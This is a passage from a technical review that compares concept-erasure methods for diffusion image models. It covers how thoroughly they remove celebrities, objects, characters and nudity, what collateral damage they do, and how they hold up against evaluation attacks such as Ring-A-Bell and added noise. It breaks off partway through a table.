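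### Adding contextual variants to adversarial methods

Developers can combine a varied list with a worst-case search. Pham and colleagues added contextual variants to Receler and AdvUnlearn. They also added embedding mixup to RECE, but this barely changed the results. In the table, each pair of figures for Receler and AdvUnlearn is the score without the variants, then with them.

| Method and target | Measure of erasure | Measure of preservation |
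|---|---|---|
| Receler, Henry Cavill | GPT-score (lower is better): 0.00 → 0.00 | GPT-score (higher is better): 47.07 → 55.60 |
| AdvUnlearn, garbage truck | ESR-5 (higher is better): 0.992 → 0.976 | PSR-5 (higher is better): 0.936 → 0.952 |
| AdvUnlearn, five objects | ESR-5 (higher is better): 0.990 → 0.974 | PSR-5 (higher is better): 0.604 → 0.916 |

The largest gain is for AdvUnlearn with five objects erased at once. Without contextual variants, the classifier's top five predictions included the correct object for 60.4% of the pictures of objects to keep. With contextual variants, this rose to 91.6%, close to the original model's 96.1%. The share of pictures for which the top prediction was correct rose from 45.9% to 73.2%.

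But erasure became slightly worse. The share of test prompts that still produced a recognisable erased object rose from 1.0% to 2.6%, or from about 25 to 65 of the 2,500 prompts. Many developers would accept that for such a large improvement in preservation, though perhaps not if they were removing illegal content.

For Receler, the variants repaired only part of the damage. Its score for other celebrities rose by 8.53 points to 55.60, but plain ESD scored 80.03. Receler's GPT-score for erasure was already the best possible, so it couldn't improve. CLIP-i rose from 51.61 to 52.90, so the pictures for Cavill's prompts became slightly more like the original model's.

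The erasure prompts in these tests name the target and place it in different scenes or framings, and the remaining prompts measure preservation. None of the tests measured resistance to attack. Pham and colleagues ran attacks on other methods, such as ESD, UCE and their diversified versions, but not on these three combinations, so we don't know whether AdvUnlearn stays robust when a developer adds contextual variants.

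There is some reason to doubt it, since raising $\gamma$ improved preservation but weakened robustness in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. It also depends on how the two methods are combined, which Pham and colleagues don't explain. The inner loop could start from a different contextual variant at each update, which would widen the search. If the variants instead replaced some of the adversarial prompts, the model would train less against the worst cases.

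The preservation gain might not come from the varied wording either. As with Diversified-ESD, the combined method may have replaced negative guidance with an anchor, and that change alone could have reduced the damage to other objects. Running UnlearnDiffAtk on AdvUnlearn with an anchor, with and without the contextual variants, would test both questions at once.

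## How well do image models trained this way resist rewording and attack?

Training with varied prompts usually makes it harder to bring back a concept by typing its name, though for some methods it made the bare keyword more effective at bringing back an erased object. This training is much less reliable against descriptions that leave the name out.

Most of the evidence comes from Pham and colleagues, who tested five existing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with and without their technique. The five were ESD, UCE and three output-based methods, AP, AGE and ACE. AP identifies the concepts that unlearning would damage most and protects them. AGE chooses the anchor during training, and ACE is also designed to stop people from editing the erased concept into an existing picture.

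By the paper's own count, the diversified version erased the target better in 18 of 25 comparisons, tied in four and did worse in three. That count is a little generous, because one of the ties is for erasing the video-game character Mario with UCE, where adding the technique raised the average GPT-score from 21.78 to 26.58, making Mario easier to recognise.

### Objects in scenes and on their own

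In the most detailed test of wording, Pham and colleagues erased five objects at once: cassette players, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and French horns. They then generated pictures from 2,500 prompts, ranging from the bare keyword ("Image of Cassette Player") to scenes and views from different distances. The table shows the percentage of pictures where a classifier's top five predictions did not include the object, so higher is better.

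| Method | Bare keyword | Scene | Close-up | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 93.4 | 64.4 | 77.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| Diversified-ESD | 69.2 | 86.4 | 85.4 | 81.0 | 88.6 |
| AP | 96.6 | 76.2 | 87.8 | 75.4 | 78.6 |
| Diversified-AP | 69.6 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 81.4 | 89.8 |
| UCE | 86.4 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| Diversified-UCE | 87.6 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| AGE | 81.4 | 57.2 | 68.2 | 55.6 | 60.2 |
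| Diversified-AGE | 96.2 | 94.6 | 98.4 | 92.8 | 95.0 |

Plain ESD trains only on the keyword. It keeps the object out of 93.4% of pictures when the prompt is the bare keyword, but only 64.4% when the prompt adds a scene. Diversified-ESD raises the rate for scenes to 86.4% but lowers the rate for the bare keyword to 69.2%. AP has the same problem.

Whether the plain or diversified version is better depends on how often people type bare keywords. If bare keywords made up more than about 37% of requests, plain ESD would let fewer objects through than Diversified-ESD. For AP, the threshold is about 22%. Bare keywords make up about 20% of the benchmark, so diversification improves AP's overall rate only slightly, from 82.9% to 83.6%.

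Surprisingly, erasing an object in 20 scenes doesn't erase it when the prompt is only the object's name. In the earlier linear illustration, training on 20 scenes shifted the bare name by 98% of the full amount, so the real network must treat the two kinds of prompt more differently than the linear illustration does. The end-of-text vectors, which accumulate the meaning of the whole prompt, may be part of the reason. In training they always contained a scene as well as the object, but with the bare name they contain only the object.

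The loss doesn't affect every method or target. UCE and AGE both did better on the bare keyword with diversification, and when Pham and colleagues erased Mario with ESD, the score on his bare name improved from 9.75 to 0.50. But when ten celebrities were erased together, the plain versions of ESD, AP and AGE were again slightly better on bare names than the diversified ones. The problem seems to arise when several targets are erased at once. Each target then gets a smaller share of the training, so the change may have less chance to spread from the scenes to the keyword.

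Putting the keyword back into the training set, paired with its anchor, would probably repair much of the damage. The loss is compatible with training on both the keyword and the scenes, and plain ESD easily erases the keyword when the model trains on it. As one prompt among 21, the keyword would get only about 5% of an object's updates, so a developer might want to sample it more often. KSCU already does something similar by training on the original concept first and altered prompts later. Pham and colleagues don't report a version that includes the keyword, so we don't know how much this would help.

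The gains on scenes may also be larger than they would be in ordinary use. The test prompts in the "Scene" column follow the same rule as the training prompts, and the paper doesn't say whether any prompts appear in both sets. Memorising the training scenes can't explain all of the improvement, because Diversified-ESD also gained 16.4 points on long-range views. But those prompts still name the object near the beginning and add details afterwards. The test doesn't cover rewordings such as "a battered old tape deck".

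### Celebrities and painting styles

Varied prompts helped every method when Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities at once. They measured resemblance in 2,000 pictures generated from prompts that all name the actor.

| Method | GPT-score, keyword version (lower is better) | GPT-score, diversified version (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.48 | 2.83 |
| ESD | 11.78 | 5.50 |
| AP | 13.55 | 6.10 |
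| AGE | 18.84 | 12.59 |
| ACE | 29.45 | 13.53 |

The reductions range from about a third to a little over half. Results for Henry Cavill alone were similar or better, with AGE's score falling from 11.78 to 3.08 and AP's from 2.20 to 1.30. The underlying method still matters a great deal. Plain UCE, with a score of 4.48, erased the ten celebrities more thoroughly than any of the diversified output-based methods, but it also did a lot of damage to images of other celebrities.

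Erasing Kelly McKernan's painting style gave mixed results. Erasure should lower the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches the whole prompt, on prompts for her style. Diversification instead raised it for ESD (30.33 to 31.45), AGE (30.26 to 31.10) and ACE (30.67 to 33.29). This may not mean that more of her style survived. As Pham and colleagues point out, a picture that keeps the requested subject, such as a fox, but loses the style can score higher than one that loses the subject and keeps some of the style. Human ratings like those that Gandikota and colleagues collected for ESD would be a better test of whether the style survived.

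### Mario with and without his name

The tests on Mario include prompts that name him and a description that leaves out his name. Pham and colleagues described a short, stocky Italian plumber with a red hat, a thick moustache, blue overalls and white gloves, drawn in Nintendo's style and placed in the Mushroom Kingdom, where the games are set. The first two columns of scores in the table are averages over four kinds of prompt that name him.

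| Method | Named, keyword version | Named, diversified version | Described, keyword version | Described, diversified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 7.7 | 12.1 | 77.25 | 84.63 |
| ESD | 8.2 | 2.1 | 48.50 | 59.13 |
| AP | 6.0 | 2.3 | 38.13 | 33.75 |
| AGE | 9.9 | 5.2 | 15.38 | 9.38 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.38 | 5.25 |

With ESD, varied prompts cut the score by three-quarters when the prompt named Mario but raised it by more than ten points when the prompt described him. With AP, the score fell by about 60% for prompts that named him but by only 11% for the description. This is to be expected, because every training prompt contains the word "Mario". The model learns to ignore that word in many situations but gets no direct training on the hat, the moustache or the overalls.

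Diversified-UCE has a more specific weakness. The words it blends with "Mario" include "plumber", and its preservation term then protects those words. The description also contains "plumber", so the method may be protecting part of what lets the description bring Mario back. The same problem appeared in the earlier linear illustration, where protecting what the target shares with other concepts made a description more effective at bringing the target back.

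Another character's name can have a similar effect. When the prompts put Mario with Princess Peach, his score under UCE was 17.25 without diversification and 33.13 with it, far higher than when he appeared alone. UCE redirects the vectors for "Mario", but the original model presumably learned the name "Princess Peach" from many pictures containing both characters. Diversified-ESD did much better on these prompts, scoring 6.00 compared with 17.88 for plain ESD.

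The results for descriptions come from a single example, which Pham and colleagues ran with 200 random seeds. The seeds show how much the pictures vary for that wording, but not whether another description would work better or worse. The score also shouldn't be expected to reach zero, because the judge takes colours and body shape into account, and a model never trained on pictures of Mario could still draw a stout man in a red hat and blue overalls from the description.

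The judge is a vision-language model, and it makes mistakes. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) checked how accurately two smaller models identified concepts in pictures. InternVL2.5-8B was right 83.2% of the time for Disney characters and 82.5% for art styles. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller relative of the judge that Pham and colleagues used, was right 85.1% and 76.1% of the time. Some errors will affect both versions of a method equally and cancel out in a comparison, but a fall from 38.13 to 33.75 is still too small to rely on without human checks or repeated training runs.

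### Nudity

To measure nudity, Pham and colleagues used NudeNet to count exposed body parts in images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts. Diversification reduced the count from 377 to 212 for ESD, from 355 to 172 for AP, from 300 to 244 for AGE and from 253 to 196 for UCE. ACE's count rose slightly, from 39 to 49, but stayed far below the original model's 743.

The totals include armpits, bellies and feet, which make up more than half of plain ESD's count. Counting only female breasts and genitals gives almost the same improvement, from 147 to 81 for ESD and from 146 to 67 for AP.

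The improvement may not come entirely from the varied prompts, because the diversified output-based versions also tune different layers for this target. Pham and colleagues still attribute any difference solely to their technique. The change of layers could have made the diversified versions less robust, since tuning cross-attention makes the erasure depend more on the prompt's wording. Testing a keyword version that also tunes cross-attention would show whether the change helped or hurt. This objection doesn't apply to UCE's improvement, because both versions of UCE edit cross-attention. However, Diversified-UCE's pictures for everyday captions also matched their prompts less well.

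I2P is also a fairly easy test. When Moon and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 without unlearning, a classifier flagged 33.9% of the pictures from I2P prompts as inappropriate, compared with 64.7% for prompts they wrote to elicit nudity, violence and similar content. For plain ESD, the figures were 18.9% on I2P and 34.3% on their own prompts. A method can therefore do well on I2P partly because many of its prompts don't ask for anything unsafe.

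### Prompts from an attacker

The Ring-A-Bell attack searches for text whose CLIP embedding is close to the erased concept. Its prompts are often unreadable and come in three sets, with lengths of 16, 38 and 77 tokens. The table shows how often they produced nudity, as detected by NudeNet with a confidence of at least 0.5. In each pair, the keyword version is listed first and the diversified version second.

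| Method | 16 tokens (%) | 38 tokens (%) | 77 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 41.05 → 22.11 | 40.00 → 24.21 | 41.05 → 15.79 |
| ESD | 61.05 → 29.47 | 66.32 → 36.84 | 66.32 → 22.21 |
| AP | 46.32 → 38.95 | 48.42 → 41.05 | 54.47 → 38.95 |
| AGE | 32.63 → 40.00 | 34.74 → 36.84 | 31.58 → 41.05 |
| ACE | 0.00 → 0.00 | 1.05 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 1.05 |

Diversification helped ESD and UCE a lot and AP somewhat, but it made AGE easier to attack. Pham and colleagues note that AGE improves at higher thresholds, which they call stricter. At a threshold of 0.8, Diversified-AGE has lower success rates than plain AGE on all three sets. But raising the threshold only excludes pictures that the detector flags with less confidence. Lower thresholds are more relevant to a developer who wants to avoid missing nudity, and at 0.3 the success rate for the shortest prompts rose from 35.79% to 51.58%.

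Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of 1/95, so each set probably contains 95 prompts. AP's improvement on the shortest prompts would then mean 37 successful attacks instead of 44. A difference of seven could easily be chance, but the case for AP is stronger because its attack success rate fell on all three sets at all four thresholds. The thresholds aren't independent tests, though, since they are applied to the same pictures.

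Even without varied prompts, ACE resisted the attack almost completely, so diversification could improve little. But plain ACE had the worst score of the five methods on the ten celebrities. A method's success on one target or test is a poor guide to its success on another.

Pham and colleagues also used an attack from *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025). It leaves the prompt unchanged and adds extra random noise after each denoising step. The noise can move the sampler off the path that the edited model would normally take, and possibly back to the erased concept. Lu and colleagues' version repeats the process several times and keeps the image that looks most like the target.

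With ten celebrities erased, this attack gave a GPT-score of 39.63 for AP and 14.94 for Diversified-AP. The scores were 28.19 for ESD and 11.75 for its diversified version. These are large improvements, but the diversified versions also had lower scores before the attack.

| Method | GPT-score without attack | GPT-score with added noise | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.78 | 28.19 | 2.4 times |
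| Diversified-ESD | 5.50 | 11.75 | 2.1 times |
| AP | 13.55 | 39.63 | 2.9 times |
| Diversified-AP | 6.10 | 14.94 | 2.4 times |

The ratios are rough because the two columns of scores come from different numbers of prompts, but they suggest that noise multiplies the remaining resemblance by nearly as much for the diversified versions as for the others. The diversified versions do better under attack mostly because they erased the celebrities better to begin with. On five objects, added noise reduced the share of pictures without the object to 44.4% for ESD and 58.4% for Diversified-ESD. AP did slightly better without diversification (64.8%) than with it (62.0%).

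None of these attacks adapts to the model it targets. Ring-A-Bell uses the text encoder to find its prompts in advance, so every edited model is tested on the same list, and the added noise is random. An attacker who has the weights can search for a prompt that defeats a particular model, as UnlearnDiffAtk does. In Kim and colleagues' test of SAEParate, for example, Ring-A-Bell barely reduced the removal rate, while UnlearnDiffAtk nearly halved it. The good results for Diversified-ESD against Ring-A-Bell therefore don't show how well it would resist an adaptive attack.

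### What happens to KSCU without varied prompts?

Zhang and colleagues used KSCU to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with and without Prompt Augmentation, then ran UnlearnDiffAtk, an adaptive attack, on both models.

| Version of KSCU | Nudity removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without Prompt Augmentation | 92.5% | 51.8% |
| With Prompt Augmentation | 96.5% | 47.2% |

The first measure counts the exposed body regions that NudeNet finds in images generated from 931 sexual prompts. The original model produced 575. After unlearning, about 43 remained without augmentation and 20 with it. Augmentation halved the number remaining on ordinary prompts, but the attack still succeeded nearly half the time.

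Other settings had similar or larger effects. Reducing training from 700 updates to 500, with augmentation still on, gave 93.2% removal and an attack success rate of 50.8%. Leaving out augmentation, including its embedding noise, was therefore only a little worse than stopping training early.

The largest reduction in attack success came from changing how the model behaves with no prompt. KSCU's loss has a small term that moves the empty-prompt prediction away from nudity. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of that term by ten, the attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 30.1%, although FID rose from 14.1 to 16.3.

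An experiment on the original model motivated this term. Image generation started from the prompt "naked woman" and switched to the empty prompt partway through. Even when the switch came after only five of the 50 steps, the finished picture could still show explicit nudity. Once the partly denoised picture contains the beginnings of a naked figure, the model can develop it without help from the text. Varied prompts don't address this directly, since they only change how the model responds to the target's name.

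### Has the concept gone, or does the model avoid it?

Pham and colleagues suggest that varied prompts remove a concept more fundamentally than keyword training does. They draw on Lu and colleagues, who distinguish two ways unlearning could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still draw the concept, but prompting for it no longer produces it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. Pictures from ordinary prompts can look the same in either case, so Lu and colleagues tried several other ways to bring the concept back.

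One test used textual inversion, which uses the edited model and some pictures of the target to learn an embedding for a made-up word. In another, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, averaged over ten objects and three art styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Ordinary prompt (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | Added noise (%) | Textual inversion (%) | Finishing the original's picture (%) |
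|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 65.9 | 54.8 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 36.9 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 21.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

Task vectors and gradient ascent are more drastic forms of unlearning. The task-vector method first trains the model to produce more of the target, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent trains the model to make pictures of the target less likely.

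UCE and both versions of ESD seem to make the model avoid the concept rather than remove it, because the concept returns in every test. Gradient ascent seems to come closest to removal. Results for the methods in between vary by test, so one test isn't enough. RECE resists UnlearnDiffAtk and added noise fairly well, but textual inversion brings the concept back 58.2% of the time. Added noise almost never brings the concept back with STEREO, yet STEREO often finishes a picture of the erased concept that the original model has started. Even the task-vector method can recognisably fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* when given the rest of the painting.

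Pham and colleagues support their claim about removal mainly with tests of added noise, which RECE also resists fairly well. In their comparison, noise brings back pictures of Margot Robbie in AP, the keyword version, but not in Diversified-AP. This shows that the diversified model is harder to steer back with noise. Textual inversion would have been a tougher test, since Lu and colleagues found it the strongest of their methods overall.

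There are also reasons to think that varied prompts still lead to avoidance. The loss redirects each prompt to its anchor. More directly, a plain description with no attack still produced Mario under Diversified-ESD, with a score of 59.13. Some of that score could come from his costume alone, but the model evidently still has the knowledge needed to draw something very like him.

Lu and colleagues found that methods closer to removal tend to do more harm to unrelated concepts, whereas diversified output-based methods often do less harm than the keyword versions. Training with varied prompts might be an exception to this trade-off, but the simpler explanation is again that it redirects a wider range of prompts rather than removing the concept.

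Even very good coverage of text prompts would leave a model open to attacks through other inputs. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tests erasure with text, learned embeddings and latent inversion, which runs the sampler backwards from a picture of the erased concept to find starting noise that leads back to that picture. Existing methods did well on text, much worse on learned embeddings, and nearly failed against latent inversion when the attacker had access to the model. The same framework appears in *Multimodal Robustness Benchmark for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

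Both papers propose a defence called IRECE, which works while the model generates a picture. It uses cross-attention to find where the unwanted concept is forming, then disturbs that part of the latent. In the hardest setting, it reduced the rate at which the concept came back by up to 40%. Unlike varied prompts, it can help when the concept enters through the starting noise. But it isn't part of the model's weights, so someone running a downloaded model could leave it out.

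### Wider prompts and newer models

All the results for Diversified Unlearning in this section come from its developers. Moon and colleagues' prompt collection would make a good independent test. For each of 33 concepts, they had a language model list relevant attributes and combine up to three at a time, which produced about 10,000 prompts per concept. They also translated 1,000 prompts per concept into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese.

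The comparison includes Concept Ablation, a 2023 method that usually pairs the target concept with an anchor concept in the same 200 contexts. The table shows how often the target appeared on Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over celebrities, styles, characters and unsafe content.

| Method | English prompts (%) | Translated prompts (%) | Ring-A-Bell (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.9 | 48.9 | 49.1 |
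| Concept Ablation | 30.1 | 19.8 | 28.0 |
| UCE | 25.0 | 11.6 | 25.2 |
| ESD | 14.3 | 6.9 | 14.8 |
| Receler | 8.6 | 2.8 | 10.7 |

Of the seven methods, Concept Ablation produced the target most often in all three tests. Translation was a particular problem for celebrities, who appeared in 2.2% of its pictures from English prompts and 12.8% from translated ones. Receler, which uses adversarial training, had the lowest rates overall. These results show that a large set of contexts doesn't guarantee resistance to rewording. The methods differ in much more than their prompts, though, so the results don't show that training with contexts is harmful.

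Concept Ablation was best at keeping the rest of the picture. Moon and colleagues had a language model write questions about the other things in each prompt, then checked whether those things appeared in the image. The answer was yes 60.1% of the time for Concept Ablation, 54.8% for ESD and 49.7% for Receler. One would expect this benefit from giving the anchor the same context as the target.

Nearly all of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, where adding context after Henry Cavill's name doesn't change the vectors for the name. Flux also uses an encoder called T5, in which the vectors for each word depend on the words on both sides. Each context would therefore change the vectors for the name, so 20 contexts would train the model on 20 versions of "Cavill". That might help the unlearning spread to new wordings, but the name alone would have vectors that matched none of those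 versions, so it would be more important to keep the name alone as one of the training prompts.

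## Which related concepts are forgotten with the target, and what protects them?

After Moon and colleagues used ESD to erase the yellow cartoon character Pikachu from Stable Diffusion, the model became worse at drawing other yellow subjects. The share of pictures for "a photo of banana" that showed a banana fell from eight in ten to two in ten. Lemons fell from nine in ten to three in ten, and Minions, who are also yellow cartoon characters, fell from nine in ten to two in ten.

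Pham and colleagues argue that varied prompts cause less of this collateral forgetting, even though they change the model's response to more requests. Their results support this claim for ESD and AP, but for some other methods the varied prompts did serious damage.

### How a model loses more than the target

In Moon and colleagues' example, a model could still draw a banana after MACE erased Pikachu, but in the wrong colour. Bananas and Pikachu share a colour, so the network presumably uses some of the same internal features to draw both, and weakening those features for Pikachu also weakens them for bananas. Members of the same class share far more than a colour. Pham and colleagues give the example of "man" and "woman", whose embeddings overlap because both involve faces and bodies.

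A concept can also disappear because it often appears in the same pictures as the target. In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind SAEParate) found that some models could hardly draw people after unlearning nudity. Some models had trouble with stars after unlearning Van Gogh's style, and some had trouble with fresh water after unlearning the tench, a fish. Training that pushes a model away from everything in a picture of a nude person also pushes it away from the person.

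Erasing many targets at once does more damage to related concepts. Pham and colleagues erased either Henry Cavill alone or ten celebrities together, then measured how recognisably the model drew 15 others. The table gives the GPT-scores, where higher is better.

| Method | One erased, keyword | One erased, diversified | Ten erased, keyword | Ten erased, diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 80.03 | 85.38 | 31.68 | 46.15 |
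| AP | 84.36 | 87.70 | 14.97 | 51.15 |
| AGE | 73.50 | 78.93 | 6.98 | 12.59 |
| ACE | 74.18 | 83.85 | 76.72 | 75.05 |
| UCE | 88.97 | 90.95 (89.05 in another table) | 31.42 | 24.40 |

Erasing one celebrity slightly changes how the model draws the others. If training redirects ten celebrities' names toward an ordinary person, those changes point in similar directions and add up. In the earlier linear illustration, erasing ten actors by name instead of one raises the shift of every other actor from 0.5 to 0.91.

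ACE is the exception, but its keyword version also erased the ten celebrities least thoroughly, so it may have protected the others partly by changing the model less.

### Does context separate the target from its neighbours?

Pham and colleagues' explanation is that "a photo of Henry Cavill waving" correlates less with neighbouring concepts than his name alone, but they don't report measuring these correlations. Their experiment with noisy embeddings shows how far a prompt can move before its own object disappears, not how strongly the prompt correlates with other concepts.

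The argument can be made more precise by looking at one small training step. Suppose the program trains on prompt $x$, whose target prediction is $t_x$. The prediction for another prompt $y$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta\epsilon(y)\approx-2\lambda\,J_yJ_x^{\top}\big[\epsilon_{\theta'}(x)-t_x\big]$$

$\lambda$ is the learning rate, and $J_x$ and $J_y$ contain the derivatives of the two predictions with respect to the weights. The product $J_yJ_x^{\top}$ measures how much the two prompts depend on the same weights, so it is a reasonable definition of their correlation. The term in brackets is the error that training tries to remove.

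Adding "waving" to Cavill's name may well reduce the overlap with the plain prompt "Chris Evans", but it could increase the overlap with "Chris Evans waving", which people might also type. A fair measurement would compare Cavill's prompts with Evans's prompts both with and without the added context.

Better preservation could also come from the bracketed term, where a shared-context anchor leaves little besides the change of identity. This doesn't require a weaker correlation.

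The results also suggest that weak correlation is not a complete explanation. All the output-based methods start from the same version of Stable Diffusion, so a property of the prompts alone should help all of them. But the same recipe made ACE much worse at preservation on objects.

### Gains and losses on objects and celebrities

The table shows Pham and colleagues' results from erasing five objects at once. Erasure is the share of pictures where the erased object was missing from the classifier's top five guesses. Preservation is the share where a kept object was the top guess. The original model's preservation score was 82.4%.

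| Method | Erasure, keyword → diversified (%) | Preservation, keyword → diversified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 75.4 → 82.1 | 47.0 → 73.0 |
| AP | 82.9 → 83.6 | 60.6 → 74.1 |
| UCE | 88.7 → 90.5 | 62.3 → 60.2 |
| AGE | 64.5 → 95.4 | 77.2 → 57.4 |
| ACE | 82.9 → 88.8 | 60.5 → 43.6 |

ESD and AP improved on both measures. AGE lost 19.8 points of preservation but gained 30.9 points of erasure, which may be worthwhile because its keyword version still produced a recognisable erased object more than a third of the time. ACE's result is much harder to defend, since it lost 16.9 points of preservation and gained only 5.9 points of erasure. UCE barely changed on either measure.

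The difference between AGE and ACE is clearer when a single object is erased. For garbage trucks, diversification raised AGE's erasure from 58.4% to 100% and lowered preservation by only 2.9 points. For cassette players, ACE already removed the object every time without diversification, so adding it only lowered preservation, from 83.7% to 54.0%.

Pham and colleagues call the loss on five objects a slight decrease for AGE and UCE, and don't mention the loss for ACE. They don't explain why the recipe affects the methods so differently. AGE chooses its own anchors during training, so adding contexts may change which ones it chooses, but ACE would need another explanation.

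With ten celebrities, AP improved most. Its score for the erased celebrities fell by more than half, while its score for the others rose from 14.97 to 51.15. UCE improved erasure by 1.65 points, but its score for the others fell by 7.02. ACE did much better here than on objects. Its score for the erased celebrities fell by 15.92 points, while its score for the others fell by only 1.67.

AGE's scores suggest that it damaged the model's ability to draw celebrities in general. Its keyword version scored 18.84 for the celebrities it was meant to erase and only 6.98 for those it was meant to keep. The two sets of pictures came from different prompts, but a useful method should still score higher for the celebrities it keeps than for those it erases. The diversified version scored exactly 12.59 on both, which could be a copying error.

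### How many comparisons did varied prompts win?

Pham and colleagues summarise their experiments in 50 comparisons, covering erasure and preservation for five methods and five kinds of target. They highlight 36 wins and six ties. Their table also contains eight losses, five of them for preservation.

| Methods | Preservation wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD and AP | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| UCE, AGE and ACE | 8 | 2 | 5 |

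The claim that diversification consistently improves preservation is true for two of the five methods. The table also lists UCE's preservation of celebrities as an improvement. Three other measures improved slightly in that test, but GPT-score fell, so the result is worse if the aim is to keep faces recognisable.

A count of wins also leaves out their size. All five methods won on preserving other characters after erasing Mario, but the largest gain was 2.08 points and the smallest was 0.05. The count gives each of these gains the same weight as ACE's 16.9-point loss on objects.

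### How similar are the concepts that should stay?

Pham and colleagues tested preservation on concepts that weren't especially close to the targets. After erasing the five objects, which included churches and French horns, they checked chain saws, gas pumps, golf balls, tench and English springer spaniels. Chapels and trumpets would have been a harder test. For Mario, they used characters such as Batman, Nemo and Mickey Mouse, but not his brother Luigi, who has a similar moustache and overalls.

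Other celebrities are closer to Henry Cavill than Batman is to Mario, because they are also real people whom the model draws from their names. But Taylor Swift is still a fairly easy test. The most informative test would use dark-haired actors of about Cavill's age, or others who have played Superman.

Moon and colleagues tested concepts more closely related to the target. For each target, they took the 100 words from WordNet, an English dictionary database, that CLIP scored as most similar to it. They generated ten pictures for each word and checked whether its subject appeared. The next table shows the average results for ten copyrighted characters, along with FID on everyday COCO captions.

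| Method | FID (lower is better) | Similar concepts still drawn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.20 | 57.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 13.23 | 55.2 |
| UCE | 14.07 | 50.3 |
| MACE | 12.99 | 38.3 |
| Receler | 16.26 | 37.1 |
| ESD | 13.96 | 32.9 |

FID barely reflects these losses. MACE has a slightly better FID than the original model, but it draws a third fewer of the similar concepts. ESD's FID is close to UCE's, even though ESD loses far more of the similar concepts.

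The test uses only ten pictures per word, so the result for any single word is rough. Because the words are chosen by CLIP similarity, the list could also include other names for the target, which the model should forget. This problem matters most for nudity, where words such as "naked" would probably be near the top of the list.

After erasing nudity, Pham and colleagues measured preservation only with COCO captions. Diversified-ESD improved FID from 14.71 to 14.05, but this doesn't show whether the model can still draw a swimmer or a classical statue.

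### What should a preservation term protect?

A shared-context anchor protects the action or scene in the prompt, but it doesn't directly protect other people who look like the target. A developer can protect them with a preservation term, but someone has to choose which concepts it covers.

A long list of ordinary objects may leave out the concepts that need protection. AdvUnlearn protects a filtered list of object classes. Yet when Kim and colleagues prompted an AdvUnlearn model that had unlearned nudity to generate pictures of a person, CLIP recognised a person in only 36% of them. The filter may have removed some of the prompts that would have preserved the model's ability to depict people.

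Kim and colleagues also tested different anchor words with STEREO, again after erasing nudity. They used a detector to see how often the prompt "A person" still produced a person.

| Anchor words | Pictures with a person (%) |
|---|---|
| Object classes from ImageNet | 44 |
| A list of 3,000 common English words | 71 |
| Harmless words that GPT-5 associated with nudity | 68 |
| "Person" | 64 |
| "Figure" | 92 |

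GPT-5's list included beaches, saunas, petals and yoga, which may appear in pictures with nudity but don't directly protect people. More strangely, "figure" worked much better than "person" even though the test prompt was "A person". Kim and colleagues conclude that small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Some of the difference could also be chance, since each choice was apparently run only once.

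Choosing which concepts to erase or protect by how close they are to the target in CLIP's embedding space is also unreliable. In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) measured a distance of 0.419 from "dog" to "cat", 0.533 to "service dog", and 0.539 to "guide dog". A sphere around "dog" large enough to include guide dogs would therefore include cats. Erasing everything in it would remove cats too, while protecting everything in it would preserve guide dogs.

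### Sorting other names from similar concepts

CRCE avoids this problem by having a language model write two lists for each target, one of other names for it, which the image model should also unlearn, and one of similar concepts, which the image model should keep. For "horse", the first list includes "mare", "pony" and "equine", and the second includes "mule" and "zebra". For Tom Cruise, the first includes "Ethan Hunt" (a character he plays), and the second includes Keanu Reeves.

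The language model also says how certain it is about each entry, and CRCE converts this into a weight $C$ from 0.2 to 1. At each update, the program samples $M$ other names $a$ and $N$ similar concepts $r$, then minimises

$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta',c_e)+\frac1M\sum_a C_a\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(a)-g(c_e)\big\|_2^2+\frac1N\sum_r C_r\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(r)-\epsilon_\theta(r)\big\|_2^2$$

The first term is ordinary ESD, and $g(c_e)$ is its negative-guidance target for the original name. The second term trains every other name for the target concept toward the same prediction, so "Ethan Hunt" gets the prediction that ESD assigns to "Tom Cruise". The last term keeps predictions for Keanu Reeves and other similar concepts from changing.

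Xue and colleagues built lists for 20 objects, 15 copyrighted characters and 15 celebrities. Each list has 15 entries, ten for training and five for testing, so the tests use names and neighbours that the image model never trained on. A vision-language model judged whether each picture showed the concept.

| Method | Objects still drawn from other names (%) | Similar objects kept (%) | Celebrities still drawn from other names (%) | Similar celebrities kept (%) |
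|---|---|---|---|---|
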